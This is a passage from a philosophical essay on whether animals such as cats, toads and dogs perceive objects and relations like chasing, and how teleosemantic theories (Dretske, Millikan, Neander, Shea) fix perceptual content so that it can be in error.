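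It is hard to tell which target a neuron is following if both produce similar responses. In *A Target-Detecting Visual Neuron in the Dragonfly Locks on to Selectively Attended Targets*, Lancer, Evans and colleagues (2019) made each target flicker at its own rate. The neuron's activity carried the flicker of the selected target and no trace of the other. In a later paper, *Preattentive facilitation of target trajectories in a dragonfly visual neuron* (2022), the same group studied how this selection interacts with the neuron's stronger response to a target that has been moving along a continuous path. They concluded that this boost comes before the selection.

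These experiments show that a nervous system far simpler than a cat's can select one object over another and keep tracking it, but they don't show that the dragonfly represents its prey. The neuron's response might represent only a small dark spot moving across the eye. We would need evidence of constancy to conclude that it represents something beyond the eye. The neuron would also be a poor detector of chases, because it stops responding to one of the two targets. To represent one fly chasing another, the dragonfly would need some other state that represents both flies.

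### Whether attention must be conscious to fix reference

John Campbell argues in *Reference and Consciousness* (2002) that conscious attention lets a person know which thing a word like "that" refers to. Suppose you and a friend are looking at a crowd, and your friend makes a remark about "that woman". Even if you can reliably point to the right woman by guessing, Campbell thinks you don't know whom your friend means until you single her out in your experience. He holds that this knowledge causes and justifies what you do next, such as looking more closely at her to check whether the remark is true.

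Campbell tests the claim on blindsight. People with damage to the primary visual cortex may report seeing nothing in part of their visual field but still guess correctly what is there. Such a person can often correctly answer an experimenter's question about "that light", but in Campbell's view they don't understand the question as someone who sees the light would.

Robert Kentridge, Charles Heywood and Lawrence Weiskrantz found in 1999 that attention, at least, can operate without awareness. They studied a man known as GY, who was blind in half of his visual field. Cues about where a target was likely to appear helped him respond to targets in the blind half, although he did not see them. A cue in the blind half could also direct his attention to a different place within that half.

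A defender of Campbell can say that GY attended only to a place, not to an object. A 2013 study by Liam Norman, Heywood and Kentridge makes this reply harder to defend. They showed people with normal vision displays containing rectangles that the people could not consciously see. After a cue at one end of a rectangle, people responded faster to a target at its other end than to an equally distant target in another rectangle, so their attention had apparently spread along an object they didn't know was there.

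None of this refutes Campbell's claim about understanding words, because GY's faster responses don't show that he knew what "that light" referred to. But the cat doesn't have to understand a demonstrative. To apply Campbell's requirement to the cat, we would have to assume that a perceptual state can be about a particular dog only if the perceiver knows which dog it is about. That assumption is close to the demand for self-knowledge that the arguments from Davidson and Kant failed to establish. GY saw normally in the other half of his visual field, so his case can't show that a creature with no conscious experience at all could pick out objects. But it does give us a reason not to require consciousness for passing this test.

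### How far a wolf can stray and still seem to chase

In 2009, the psychologists Tao Gao, George Newman and Brian Scholl studied how people perceive pursuit, using discs moving on a screen. One disc, the "wolf", pursued another, the "sheep", while other discs moved haphazardly. The simplest wolf always heads straight for the sheep. To make the chase harder to see, the researchers let the wolf deviate from this path by up to a certain angle, which they called chasing subtlety. With a subtlety of 30 degrees, the wolf could head anywhere within a 60-degree window centred on the sheep.

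People found the chase easily at 0 and 30 degrees, but much less often at larger angles. When the researchers replaced the discs with shapes that had a front, the way the shapes pointed also mattered. *Life is in motion (through a chick's eye)* (Lemaire and Vallortigara, 2022), a review of this and related work, reports that people spot a chase quickly if the wolf faces the sheep and do much worse if it doesn't. In another experiment by Gao and Scholl, people could still detect a chase in which the wolf kept stopping, but they soon lost it if the wolf moved at random during the interruptions instead.

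Someone who says that one disc is chasing another may have worked it out rather than seen it. Gao, Newman and Scholl therefore also had people steer the sheep and try not to get caught, which required them to notice the wolf from its movements while they were busy escaping. People did worst when the wolf's heading was off the direct path to the sheep by an intermediate angle. A wolf that headed straight for the sheep caught it most efficiently but was easy to notice, while one that strayed very far from the direct path was hard to notice but rarely caught anything. At intermediate angles, the wolf kept getting closer without seeming to pursue the sheep. Failing to notice a real pursuit is only an omission, but seeing the wolf as wandering aimlessly would be inaccurate perception.

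Kon, Khemlani and colleagues report in *Model Predictions and Implications for Chasing Subtlety* that earlier studies of chasing subtlety had only 12 to 22 participants each. They analysed data from 97 people, who watched a red circle move among one or five others. People first reported whether the red circle was chasing anything and then clicked on the circle it was chasing. In the displays without a chase, the red circle pursued an invisible target, so people could not tell from its movement alone whether it was chasing another circle. People took about 1.8 seconds longer with six circles than with two, and about 1.2 seconds longer when the chasing subtlety was 60 degrees than when it was 0.

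Before collecting these data, Kon and colleagues had published predictions from a computer model of how people do the task. The model works as follows:

1. It finds the red circle and estimates where it is heading from its recent movement.
2. It moves a small window of attention along that path.
3. If the window meets another circle, the model creates an object file for that circle and adds one to its count.
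4. If a circle's count reaches a threshold, the model reports that the red circle is chasing it.

The model predicted very well how often people would click on the right circle in each condition, and it identified particular videos in which they would make the most mistakes. It was too slow to rule out a chase, and it wrongly predicted that at 60 degrees people would miss more chases with two circles than with six. Its success suggests that an observer could detect a pursuit by repeatedly checking what lies ahead of a moving object, without any idea of what the pursuer wants. But neither the model nor the people had to identify the pursuer, because it was always the red circle.

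These experiments also provide less evidence about seeing fleeing than about seeing pursuit. In the search displays used by Gao, Newman and Scholl, the sheep did not react to the wolf, like the rabbit that runs for its burrow without noticing the dog. The sheep fled only when a person steered it. Someone who correctly sees the wolf chasing the sheep may therefore not see the sheep as fleeing, or may see it as fleeing when it isn't.

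### Objects, attention and a false appearance of pursuit

Detecting a chase seems to depend on picking out the objects first. *The 'Units' of Perceived Animacy* (van Buren, Gao and Scholl, 2016) describes an experiment in which a "wolf" disc again chased a "sheep" disc among distractors, but with thin lines joining some of the discs in pairs. People detected the chase readily when the lines joined only distractors. They did much worse when one line joined the wolf to a distractor and another joined the sheep to a different distractor, although the wolf and the sheep moved exactly as before. The lines made each of them one end of a larger object. This is good evidence that human vision relates whole objects to each other, rather than any two features that happen to move in the right way.

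A dog on a lead can also look as if it is chasing a cat, even though a line connects the dog to its owner and its path is erratic. Tang, Xu and colleagues use this example to argue that lines and detours impair the perception of animacy only under certain conditions, and that a more general theory should take account of the physical constraints on an agent. But the lead doesn't stop us from seeing the dog as a separate object, so the example is compatible with van Buren and colleagues' conclusion.

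Detecting a chase also depends on attention. In *Linking perceptual animacy to attention* (2013), Hauke Meyerhoff and colleagues found that people became slower and less accurate at detecting a chase as the number of objects on the screen grew. Each extra object added about twice as much time to this task as to a search for two objects of the same colour. If chases stood out at once, as a single red dot does among green ones, extra objects would have added little or no time. Meyerhoff and colleagues concluded that people have to search through the objects a few at a time. In *The Cognitive Architecture of Perceived Animacy*, Gao, Baker and colleagues combine this kind of selection with an earlier stage that scans the whole display at once for goal-directed movement. In their model, the early stage yields candidates, and attention then helps people work out what each is trying to do.

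The cat on the wall has an easier task, since only two animals are moving and its visual system already favours both. But an animal can attend to two others without perceiving a relation between them, and it can get the relation wrong while getting everything else right. Gao, Gregory McCarthy and Scholl demonstrated this kind of error in people in 2010 with what they called the wolfpack effect. Several darts moved at random but kept pointing at a moving disc, and people had the impression that the darts were pursuing the disc together. The impression faded if the darts pointed at right angles to the disc. It also made people worse at detecting a real chase among such darts, and when they steered a disc themselves, they kept away from darts that pointed at it.

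A person who experiences the wolfpack effect correctly picks out the darts and the disc and is right about which way the darts point, but the darts aren't chasing the disc. This looks like an inaccurate perception of a relation, although a sceptic might treat it as Siegel treats the soap that looks like a lemon, and say that people accurately see darts facing a disc and then mistakenly judge that the darts are chasing it. The effect on steering makes this less plausible, because people avoided the darts even though this didn't help them. But people might also avoid darts that merely face them, without perceiving any pursuit. To decide between these explanations, we would need to know whether people expect the darts to catch up with the disc.

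### Chasing displays in front of animals and infants

Animals can't report a chase, so researchers usually measure where the animals look. Judit Abdai's group showed dogs a chasing pair and a pair whose movements were unrelated, side by side, first as dots and later as triangles that pointed where they were going. *Perception of animate motion in dogs* (Abdai, 2025) reports that in both studies the dogs, like human adults, soon turned their attention to the unrelated pair. Abdai attributes this to the observers quickly recognising the chase and then looking at the pair they had not yet understood. Hunting dogs bred for chasing and those bred for retrieving showed no overall difference in preference.

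The experiment with 30 cats also included 28 dogs, which showed no preference in the first ten-second display and looked longer at the unrelated pair in the second. The cats shifted in the opposite direction, favouring the unrelated pair from the first seconds. Abdai and colleagues had expected cats that saw a chase to look longer at the chasing pair at first, or to show no preference, so they declined to explain the cats' behaviour by rapid recognition of the chase. They also excluded 33 of the 61 dogs they tested, 24 of them for looking at the screen for less than a second in one of the displays. The remaining dogs, which did watch the triangles on the screen, may not be typical of dogs in general.

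*Novel approach to study the perception of animacy in dogs* (Abdai, Baño Terencio and Miklósi, 2017) avoids some of these problems by using moving objects in a room. Twenty-four dogs watched two demonstrations with remote-controlled cars. In one, a car chased another, taking shortcuts round obstacles and always facing its target, which sped up when the pursuer came within about a metre. In the other, the cars followed separate routes with similar numbers of sharp turns and accelerations. The researchers changed the bodies of the cars between demonstrations. Afterwards, each dog met one car from each demonstration, both with a tennis ball attached. The dogs had looked at the two demonstrations for about the same length of time, but they approached the car from the chase sooner and were quicker to touch and grab its ball.

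The dogs had evidently linked something they saw during the chase to a particular car and retained it, much as an object file would. It is less clear what they linked to the car. One car always chased the other, and a dog that remembered only that a car had moved together with another would also have preferred that car.

Experiments on birds and monkeys leave a similar gap. Lemaire and Vallortigara describe pigeons that were trained to distinguish chases from other movements and did so consistently, but never reached the researchers' standard for success. Squirrel monkeys learned to tell a chase from randomly moving shapes. In both cases, training may have taught the animals to use some simpler feature of the displays. Chicks that had never seen anything before showed no preference for agents whose movements were linked in space, but preferred agents whose movements were unpredictable in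 time. Lemaire and Vallortigara conclude that it is still unknown whether chicks are born able to detect chasing itself.

Human infants distinguish these displays early. In *Young infants' sensitivity to movement information specifying social causality* (1997), Rochat, Morgan and Carpenter showed adults and three- to six-month-old infants a pair of coloured discs chasing each other beside a pair moving independently. The displays differed only in whether the discs' movements depended on each other. Abdai's review reports that five-month-olds, like adults and dogs, came to look more at the independent discs.

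### What looking times leave out

An animal that looks longer at one display than another may be responding to how closely the objects stay together or how predictable their movements are. Abdai accepts that dogs may respond to predictability rather than to chasing. Knowing which display the animal looked at longer doesn't help much either. Researchers can explain longer looking at the chase by interest in it, and longer looking at the other display by quick recognition of the chase, so either result fits the view that the animal saw a chase.

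An animal might recognise a chase as a chase without representing who is chasing whom. On Schellenberg's account, a perceptual capacity can have the function of singling out events as well as objects. A cat watching a dog chase a rabbit might use a capacity that singles out chases, just as it might have one for loud noises. Its state would amount to "a chase there", and would be wrong if there were no chase, but it would be the same if the rabbit were chasing the dog.

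Adults register roles very quickly. *Thematic roles*, a review of research on how people divide events into an agent (the one who acts) and a patient (the one acted on), describes an experiment by Alon Hafri, Anna Papafragou and John Trueswell. People saw pictures of events, such as a girl pushing a boy, with each picture shown for only 37 milliseconds. They answered questions like "Is the boy performing the action?" correctly more often than chance. The review notes that they might have done this using roles specific to each event, such as pusher and pushed, without a general idea of an agent. For the cat, the specific roles of chaser and chased would be enough.

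The best evidence on whether other animals perceive roles such as chaser and chased comes from primates. Meewis, Fagot and colleagues, in *Agent Preference in Chasing Interactions in Guinea Baboons (Papio papio)* (2025), trained 13 baboons to respond when one shape in a chase changed colour. The baboons responded faster when the chaser changed colour than when the shape it was chasing did. The researchers could not explain the difference by the chaser's pattern of movement or its position. So the baboons' attention probably depended on each shape's role in the chase, which would not happen if they could only detect a chase without distinguishing the roles. We can't tell from this result whether the baboons kept track of which shape the chaser was after.

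Apes also seem to follow roles in more natural scenes. *Humans and great apes visually track event roles in similar ways* (2024) reports that both groups mostly looked back and forth between agent and patient, while six-month-old human infants looked mainly at the background. In *A universal preference for animate agents in hominids*, chimpanzees, gorillas, orangutans and humans watched videos of two individuals interacting and then chose between still images of them. All groups preferred animate agents. To choose this way, an ape has to remember something about each individual from the video and match it to the picture, although it might remember only that one of them had been more active.

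### Swapping the roles

A better test would keep the same chase but swap the roles. In 2004, Philippe Rochat, Tricia Striano and Rebecca Morgan showed infants one coloured disc chasing another until the infants began to lose interest, then reversed the roles. Infants of about eight to ten months looked longer after the reversal, but younger ones didn't. Together with the earlier study, this suggests that infants can tell a chase from unrelated movement several months before they are sensitive to who is chasing whom. Cats could remain at that earlier stage throughout their lives.

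Longer looking after a reversal could have a simpler explanation, because a pursuer and its target tend to move differently. For instance, the pursuer cuts corners. If a triangle chases a square and the two then change places, an animal could notice that the triangle now moves as the square did, without relating the two shapes. To rule this out, researchers could use the unrelated pair from the cat experiment, whose movements come from two different chases, and swap the shapes in that pair too. Some cats would first watch the triangle chase the square until they lost interest, and others would first watch the unrelated pair. The table shows which changes should renew a cat's interest, depending on what the cat registers.

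| What the cat registers | A chase gives way to an unrelated pair | The shapes change places in a chase | The shapes change places in an unrelated pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that two movements are linked | Interest returns | No change | No change |
| Only how each shape moves | No change | Interest returns | Interest returns |
| Who is chasing whom | Interest returns | Interest returns | No change |

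A real cat may register several of these things at once, so its interest might return after all three changes. The researchers would then have to show that exchanging the shapes has a larger effect when one chases the other than when the two are unrelated. They should also vary the paths, colours and starting positions from one display to the next, so that a cat can't succeed by remembering a particular film.

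Instead of measuring looking times, researchers could reward an animal for choosing the chaser. After training, they would introduce new shapes and swap their roles between trials. They would also include unrelated pairs in which one shape moves exactly as a chaser did in an earlier film. An animal that had learned to recognise a chaser's style of movement would keep choosing that shape, while one that relied on the relation between the shapes should choose at chance, because the shape is no longer chasing anything. The training might teach the animal a distinction it would not have made by itself, so success would show what its perception can support but not what it ordinarily sees.

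Neither version separates fleeing from being followed. To separate them, the displays need two kinds of sheep that a wolf pursues equally closely. One kind would turn away whenever the wolf came near. The other would make turns of the same size and number, but at times unrelated to the wolf's movements. An animal that passed the role-swap test but treated the two kinds of sheep alike would have a state about pursuit and none about fleeing. Suppose the cat were such an animal. If its state presented the dog as pursuing the rabbit when both were running from a grass fire, it would be wrong. It would not be wrong about the rabbit running for its burrow, because its state would not present the rabbit as fleeing.

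## Fixing what the state says, so that it can be wrong

Someone pulls a toy rabbit across the lawn on a string, and the cat crouches to pounce. The cat is wrong if its state presents a rabbit, but right if the state presents only something small, furry and fast-moving. The fact that a state concerns things in the world and picks out individual animals doesn't determine which of these contents it has, and until we know the content, we can't say whether the cat has made an error.

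### Why correlation leaves no room for error

Suppose rabbits and decoys always trigger a certain state in the cat's visual system, and nothing else does. Of every 1,000 things that trigger it, 900 are rabbits and 100 are decoys. One simple theory is that the state stands for whatever it correlates with most reliably.

| Candidate content | How often it fits when the state fires | Errors in 1,000 firings |
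|---|---|---|
| Rabbit | 90% | 100 |
| Rabbit or decoy | 100% | 0 |

On this theory the content is "rabbit or decoy", so the cat never makes a mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem, because the content becomes a list joined by "or". Watching the cat for longer only lengthens the list. If a hat blowing across the lawn triggers the state, the content becomes "rabbit, decoy or hat", so every apparent error counts as a correct response. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* gives the example of a person who sees a cow through the window at night and takes it for a horse. If correlation fixed the content, the person's state would mean "horse, or cow at night", and it would be correct.

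Lowering the required correlation to 90 per cent would not single out "rabbit", because "rabbit or decoy" and "animal" would meet that requirement too. The result would also depend on how many toys people pulled across lawns. If half the triggers were decoys, "rabbit" would fail the test even though nothing in the cat had changed.

Teleosemantic theories base the standard on biological function instead. Past hearts pumped blood and also made a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped animals survive and reproduce, so pumping is the heart's function. A state could likewise have the function of representing rabbits even when a toy triggers it, just as a failing heart still has the function of pumping blood. Supporters of these theories disagree about which function determines a state's content, and they have debated this mostly through examples of frogs and toads.

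### What makes a toad snap

The argument began with the frog's "bug detectors". According to the University of Basel's *The Foundations of Cognition*, Jerome Lettvin and his colleagues placed an aluminium dome around a frog's eye, used magnets to move small dark objects inside it, and recorded the signals in the optic nerve. Small, dark, moving things in a pond are often flies, so philosophers asked whether the frog's state was about flies or about anything small, dark and moving.

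Ewert's *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads* describes later, more detailed experiments. Black shapes circled a common toad at a constant speed against a white background, and the researchers counted how often the toad turned towards each shape. The toad turned often towards a stripe that moved lengthwise, as a worm does, but rarely or never towards the same stripe moving crosswise. Toads make this distinction soon after they stop being tadpoles, before they have caught any prey.

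Certain neurons in the toad's midbrain, which Ewert calls T5.2, respond much as the whole animal does. In freely moving toads, such a neuron fired faster and faster at a wormlike stripe, and then the toad turned. When the stripe moved crosswise, the neuron fired once or twice and the toad stayed still. Electrical stimulation near these neurons made toads orient and snap with no prey in sight. The neurons' selectivity depends on inhibition from a neighbouring region, the pretectal thalamus. After damage to that region, toads treated every moving object as prey and no longer tried to escape from anything.

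In the freely moving animals, cells in this part of the midbrain also responded to an object's real size, while cells in the retina responded to its visual angle. Earlier recordings from immobilised toads had found that both responded to the angle. The newer result is some evidence of size constancy, so the activity of the T5.2 cells may well be about something beyond the eye. But the stripe was an inedible object, not a worm, and whether the toad was wrong about it depends on which theory we use to decide what the cells' activity represents.

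### Dretske on indicating

Fred Dretske held that a state represents what it has the function of indicating. In his sense, a state indicates a rabbit only if, in the conditions that hold at the time, there is always a rabbit when the state occurs. The state acquires this function when evolution or learning recruits it to control movement because it indicates rabbits. After that, the state can be wrong, because it can occur when there is no rabbit.

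By this standard, the cat's state does not indicate rabbits at all, because a rabbit is present only 90 per cent of the time when the state occurs. The state can have the function of indicating rabbits only if it acquired that function at a time or place without decoys. Jerry Fodor doubted that such conditions occur often enough in nature.

Dretske worried about a different problem, which he illustrated with marine bacteria. They contain tiny magnets that pull them down along the Earth's magnetic field to low-oxygen mud, where they thrive. If someone holds a bar magnet near them, they may swim up and die. That looks like an error if the magnets' function is to indicate low-oxygen mud, but not if it is to indicate the local direction of magnetic north. Evolution favoured both, since the bacteria found the mud by following the field. A second way of finding the mud, such as a light sensor,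 would not settle what the bacteria's internal state indicates, because its content could then be "magnetic north or dim light".

Dretske therefore required, in 1986, that a creature be able to learn any number of new ways to detect the same thing. A cat can learn to expect a rabbit from a rustle, a smell or the barking of a particular dog. No fixed list of stimuli covers everything the cat might learn to use, so the rabbit is a better candidate for the content of its state than any such list. Barry Loewer objected that learning ends at death, which completes the list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out a greater difficulty, that the requirement seems to rule out inborn perception. Dretske later dropped the requirement as a condition for having content, but kept it for the kind of content that explains behaviour.

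Toads learn something about food. Feeding them by hand weakens their preference for wormlike shapes, and the preference returns if researchers inactivate a part of the forebrain involved in learning. A hand might thus become a new way for toads to detect food. But Ewert suggests that this training makes toads more ready to catch prey, non-prey and even things that look like predators. If so, the training seems mainly to make toads less selective, rather than to teach them a particular sign of food. Dretske's 1986 standard then leaves it undetermined whether the state is about food or about wormlike movement.

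### The food or the look of the food

Ruth Millikan starts with whatever uses the state, which she calls its consumer. In the toad, this is the system that turns the body and flicks out the tongue. We look at past occasions when that system helped toads survive, and ask what the state had to correspond to for the system to help. It had to correspond to food, because toads that snapped at anything else did not get fed. On Millikan's theory, a toad that snaps at a black stripe is therefore wrong.

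Her answer to the decoy problem does not depend on the 90 per cent figure, because even if only 100 of the 1,000 triggers were rabbits, those 100 would still be the ones that fed the cat's ancestors. David Papineau applies the same idea to vervet monkeys in *Teleosemantics*. The monkeys climb trees when they hear one alarm call, look up when they hear another and look down when they hear a third. Each call is true when the response to it would help them survive, which is when a leopard, an eagle or a snake, respectively, is present.

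However, the consumer may need something the animal could never recognise. Paul Pietroski imagined colour-blind creatures called kimu. A mutation gives some of them a state that occurs in response to red. They enjoy this state, so they climb a hill every morning to see the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from snorfs, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the state means that there are fewer snorfs in that direction, and she accepts this result. Yet a kimu that had never met a snorf would run towards a red flag in the middle of a crowd of them. Richard Hall raised a related problem about frogs. They did not benefit from catching an infected fly, or from catching a fly while a crow stood nearby, so the content of the frog's state might have to be "uninfected food with no crow about".

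Karen Neander starts instead with the system that produces the state. A visual system can have the function of responding to something only if past systems of that type responded to it. The toad's visual system responds to shape and movement but cannot detect nutrition, so Neander takes the content to be roughly "wormlike moving thing". To rule out the light reaching the eye as the content, she adds that evolution favoured responding to the light only as a means of responding to the thing. On this view, a toad that snaps at Ewert's stripe is right about it, but a toad can still be wrong, for example if brain damage makes the cells fire at a large square.

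Peter Schulte argues in *How Frogs See the World* that the content Millikan assigns to the frog's state fits poorly with scientific explanations of frogs, because it leaves out being small, dark and moving. This supports Neander's view, but what the cells respond to settles their content only if a state must be about something that can cause it. Millikan rejects that condition. She points out that being nutritious is invisible, and asks how a tortoise could think that there is food in some direction if the condition held.

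Evolution favoured the toad's cells because they responded to wormlike things and thereby fed the toad, so both theories appeal to real parts of the same history. Nicholas Agar combined them by giving the toad's state the content "small, dark, moving food". In *Seeing Past Causes*, Collier compares Neander's theory with one on which the state's function is to vary with its content. On that second theory, the toad's state has both "wormy" and "prey" as contents. Papineau thinks the content really is indeterminate in creatures without separate beliefs and desires, and that this is not a problem.

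### Adding what the animal has learned

Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, draws on a wider range of functions. He asks which outcomes an animal produces reliably in varied circumstances, and what has stabilised its tendency to produce them. This may be natural selection, learning from feedback, or the fact that the behaviour has kept this individual alive. The state's content is the condition whose correlation with the state most directly explains how the animal achieves those outcomes. For the toad, the outcome is getting fed, so the content is probably food at a certain place.

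Learning can change whether a response to a decoy is an error. If the cat's owner gives it fish whenever it catches the toy, then after some weeks its pounces on the toy have a function of their own, and for that task a state that fires at the toy is not in error. Training may give an artificial network functions in a similar way. Learning also matters for the cat on the wall, because nobody knows whether any wild ancestor benefited from noticing that one animal was chasing another, and we are more likely to find out whether this cat has learned that a dog chasing a rabbit leaves cats alone.

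The theories agree about clear failures and easy successes. They disagree about things that look like prey but aren't food.

| What sets off the toad's state | Dretske in 1986 | Millikan | Neander | Shea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An edible worm | Correct | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| A black stripe moving lengthwise | Unsettled | Wrong | Correct | Probably wrong |
| A worm that would poison the toad | Unsettled | Wrong | Correct | Probably wrong |
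| A large square, after brain damage | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |

None of these theories should replace the earlier test for whether a state is about something distal. *Locating representations in the brain* describes how a paramecium, a single-celled organism, swims backwards when something disturbs its cilia. On a consumer theory, its internal signal could represent a threatening obstacle and be wrong when the disturbance comes from food. But the disturbance explains everything the paramecium does, just as heat explains what *E. coli* does. It makes more sense to use functions to choose between contents after an animal has shown some constancy.

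### Whether the toad's content explains anything

Egan, in *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science*, thinks Neander has clearly won the argument with other teleosemanticists about toads. But she denies that this matters much, because researchers had to discover which cells drive the toad's turns and what sets them off before anyone could say what those cells were for. That discovery explained how toads recognise prey, and the evolutionary history added nothing. Egan regards talk of what the cells represent as a convenient way of describing what they respond to.

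Ewert's experiments with white stripes support her view. When a white stripe moved lengthwise against a black background, toads aimed at its trailing end and usually snapped behind it. With a black stripe on white, they aimed at the leading end. In both cases they aimed at the edge where the scene changed from light to dark. That change in brightness explains the miss without mentioning accuracy, and does so just as well as the natural explanation that the toad was wrong about where the front of its prey was. The experiments therefore give little support to Burge's argument from failed explanations.

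Egan also offers another standard of error, based on the mathematical function a machine computes rather than on evolution. If a machine that adds numbers goes into the state for 99 after the states for 57 and 43, it has made a mistake, because the right answer is 100. This standard works for errors of calculation but misses many errors of perception. On the hazy morning in the earlier example, the cat's visual system applied the size formula correctly and still got twice the rabbit's real length. To call this an error, we need the state to be about the rabbit's length and not only about the result of a calculation.

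### Burge's objection that useful states can be inaccurate

Burge thinks no theory of this kind can explain accuracy, because a perception can be useful without matching the world. For example, it can be useful for a cat to always see dogs as nearer than they are.

Part of this objection fails, because teleosemantic theories do not say that a state is accurate whenever it is useful. Beavers slap the water with their tails when they sense danger, and other beavers dive for cover. Even if nine slaps in ten are false alarms, the signal may still be useful, because an unnecessary dive does far less harm than being eaten. On Millikan's theory the slap means danger, because diving saves beavers only when there is danger, so the nine false alarms are inaccurate. A state can also be accurate without being beneficial, as when a frog correctly detects a fly but is eaten by a crow while snapping at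 it.

These theories have more trouble explaining an error that never varies. Suppose that a certain state in the cat always occurs when a dog is 2.5 metres away, and that we read it as "two metres". If the cat's ancestors survived because the state occurred when dogs were 2.5 metres away, then on Millikan's theory its content is 2.5 metres, and there is no error. Neander's theory gives the same result if evolution favoured producing the state in response to dogs at that distance. Mendelovici (2012) makes a similar point about colour in *Reliable Misrepresentation and Tracking Theories of Mental Representation*. Perhaps nothing is coloured, and our experiences are wrong about this in the same way every time. She argues that Dretske's and Millikan's theories have difficulty allowing for this.

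A teleosemanticist can reply by looking at what else the cat does with the state. If the same state guides its jumps, and those jumps succeed when the wall is two metres away, we have a reason to read the state as "two metres" and to say that the cat gets the distance to dogs wrong. If the cat uses the state only to keep away from dogs, it is hard to see why "two metres" would be a better reading than "2.5 metres". Burge is right that function and accuracy are different, but he has not shown that functions can't help to fix the content by which we judge accuracy. A single function may not be enough to fix that content, though.

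### A cat with no history

Donald Davidson imagined particles colliding by chance to form an exact copy of him, which philosophers call Swampman. The copy walks and talks as he does but has no ancestors and has never learned anything. If functions come from history, nothing in Swampman has a function, so on a teleosemantic theory none of his states is about anything. A cat that formed this way on the garden wall would watch the dog and the rabbit exactly as the real cat does, but on this theory its state would be neither right nor wrong.

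Many people find this absurd. Dretske answered by imagining that a storm in a junkyard happens to assemble a copy of his old car. The needle of its "fuel gauge" doesn't move when the amount of fuel changes. Nobody designed the gauge to do anything, so it isn't failing to do anything, even though we may want to call it broken. Millikan and Neander reply that intuitions about imaginary cases can't refute a theory of what representation really is. Similarly, people might once have called a liquid water because it looked like water, but they would have been mistaken if it had a different chemical make-up.

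Shea can accept more of the intuition. On his account, functions can also come from an individual's own learning and survival, so a swamp creature starts without content but can gain it. The swamp cat might pounce short a few times, adjust and begin to catch things. Its successes would then help explain why it pounces as it does, and its states could be wrong about distance.

On its first pounce, the swamp cat misses by the same amount as an ordinary cat and for the same physical reasons, so it seems odd that only the ordinary cat misjudged the distance. Shea's view limits this oddity to a brief period but does not remove it. Counting the first pounce as an error requires a standard based on how the cat is organised now, not on how it came to be that way. For real cats the choice makes little practical difference, since they all have ancestors and a past.

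### What 736 researchers would call a misrepresentation

If scientists agreed about when a brain state is wrong, their usage might help settle these disputes. In *Investigating the concept of representation in the neural and psychological sciences*, Favela and Machery (2023) surveyed researchers to test how they use the idea. They sent 14,338 recruitment emails and advertised online, and 736 people completed the survey. After exclusions, the analysis covered neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers.

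Participants read short descriptions of experiments in which part of a brain responded to pictures, mostly of faces. They then rated six descriptions of the response on a seven-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". Two were causal (the brain "responds to" or "processes" the picture), one concerned carrying information, and three implied that the response was about something ("represents", "is about" and "identifies"). There were four studies:

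1. Some participants read about a single neuron and others about a whole brain area. This made almost no difference to their answers.
2. The area responded only to faces, or to faces and houses. Psychologists were more willing to say that it represented faces when it responded to nothing else. Among neuroscientists the difference was too small to count as a finding.
3. Some participants learned only that the area's activity went with faces, while others also learned that it belonged to a wider network for recognising them. This made no detectable difference to whether they called the activity a representation.
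4. An area that responded to faces responded once to a house. Participants rated whether the response was a mistake, including whether it misrepresented the house.

In the fourth study, neuroscientists and psychologists leaned towards disagreeing that there was misrepresentation, although Favela and Machery had predicted that scientists would be willing to speak of it. Philosophers were less reluctant. In the other studies, neuroscientists and psychologists readily accepted the causal descriptions but on average neither agreed nor disagreed that the brain represented the picture. Yet a very large majority said that cognition involves representations. Favela and Machery conclude that the concept of representation is imprecise, perhaps too imprecise to separate representations from natural signs such as smoke, which can't misrepresent fire. They suggest reforming the concept or giving it up.

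The fourth study came close to a real case of the disjunction problem. The participants could suppose that the area was for faces and its response to a house was a mistake, or that it responded to faces and occasionally to a house. A single response doesn't show which is right. In a discussion below Favela and Machery's *Precis of “Investigating the Concept of Representation”*, a reader suggested that scientists may want to know much more about what a brain area does before they call its response a mistake. Favela and Machery accepted that their data could not rule this out, though they noted that the area's role in face perception is well known. The third study doesn't count against teleosemantics either, because it described the area's part in a network, not what evolution or learning had favoured it for.

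Richmond (2023), in a *Commentary* on the survey, disputes the conclusion for another reason. Favela and Machery assume that a scientific concept is useful only if it sorts things into those it applies to and those it doesn't. But researchers have modelled traffic as a fluid without believing that it is one, and have studied misinformation with tools made for studying viruses. "Representation" may help scientists build models of the brain in the same way. If Richmond is right, the survey isn't enough reason to discard the concept. But researchers could usefully model a state of the cat's brain as representing a rabbit and still not know whether the cat was wrong about the toy.

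### Telling an error from a wider content

Someone who wants to know whether the cat is wrong about the toy rabbit can test the candidates against each other:

1. Offer decoys that differ from a rabbit in one respect at a time, such as a toy with the right shape but no smell, or a ball of fur that moves as a rabbit does. The cat's reactions show which features its state depends on, and so roughly what content Neander would assign.
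2. Change the environment so that the usual signs no longer go with rabbits. For some weeks, let furry moving things be toys and let a particular rustle come before each real rabbit. A cat that begins to wait for the rustle and ignores the fur is following rabbits by a new route, as Dretske required.
3. Watch what the cat does after it has caught a decoy. It may sniff the toy, drop it and leave it alone the next day while still hunting rabbits.

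In *What's inside a thinking animal?*, Millikan explains why success in practice is good evidence that an animal is identifying things correctly. A dog called Rover can recognise the same person by sight, voice or smell. He also has to handle cats and rabbits differently, because a cat may run up a tree or turn and scratch him, while a rabbit may dive into the brush. If he regularly does the right thing with each, whichever sense he first noticed it by, he is probably identifying them correctly.

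Suppose the cat catches 50 rabbits and 50 toys, eats all the rabbits and drops 48 of the toys. If its state meant only "rabbit or decoy", we couldn't explain why catching a toy changes what it does next. "Rabbit" and "food" both explain this better, and the experimenter would have to add other edible animals to decide between them. Corrections such as dropping the toy are useful because they show what the animal itself treats as a failure, but an animal that never corrects itself may still be wrong, as people are when a stick looks bent in water.

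An animal can change its behaviour without correcting a mistake. When Ewert's group repeatedly showed toads the same wormlike object, the toads stopped trying to catch it, but a differently marked one could immediately bring back the full response. The toads had grown used to the object and had not necessarily learned that it wasn't prey. To distinguish getting used to an object from correcting a mistake about it, researchers could show an animal two objects equally often and let only one of them turn out to be food. An animal that had merely grown used to them would lose interest in both.

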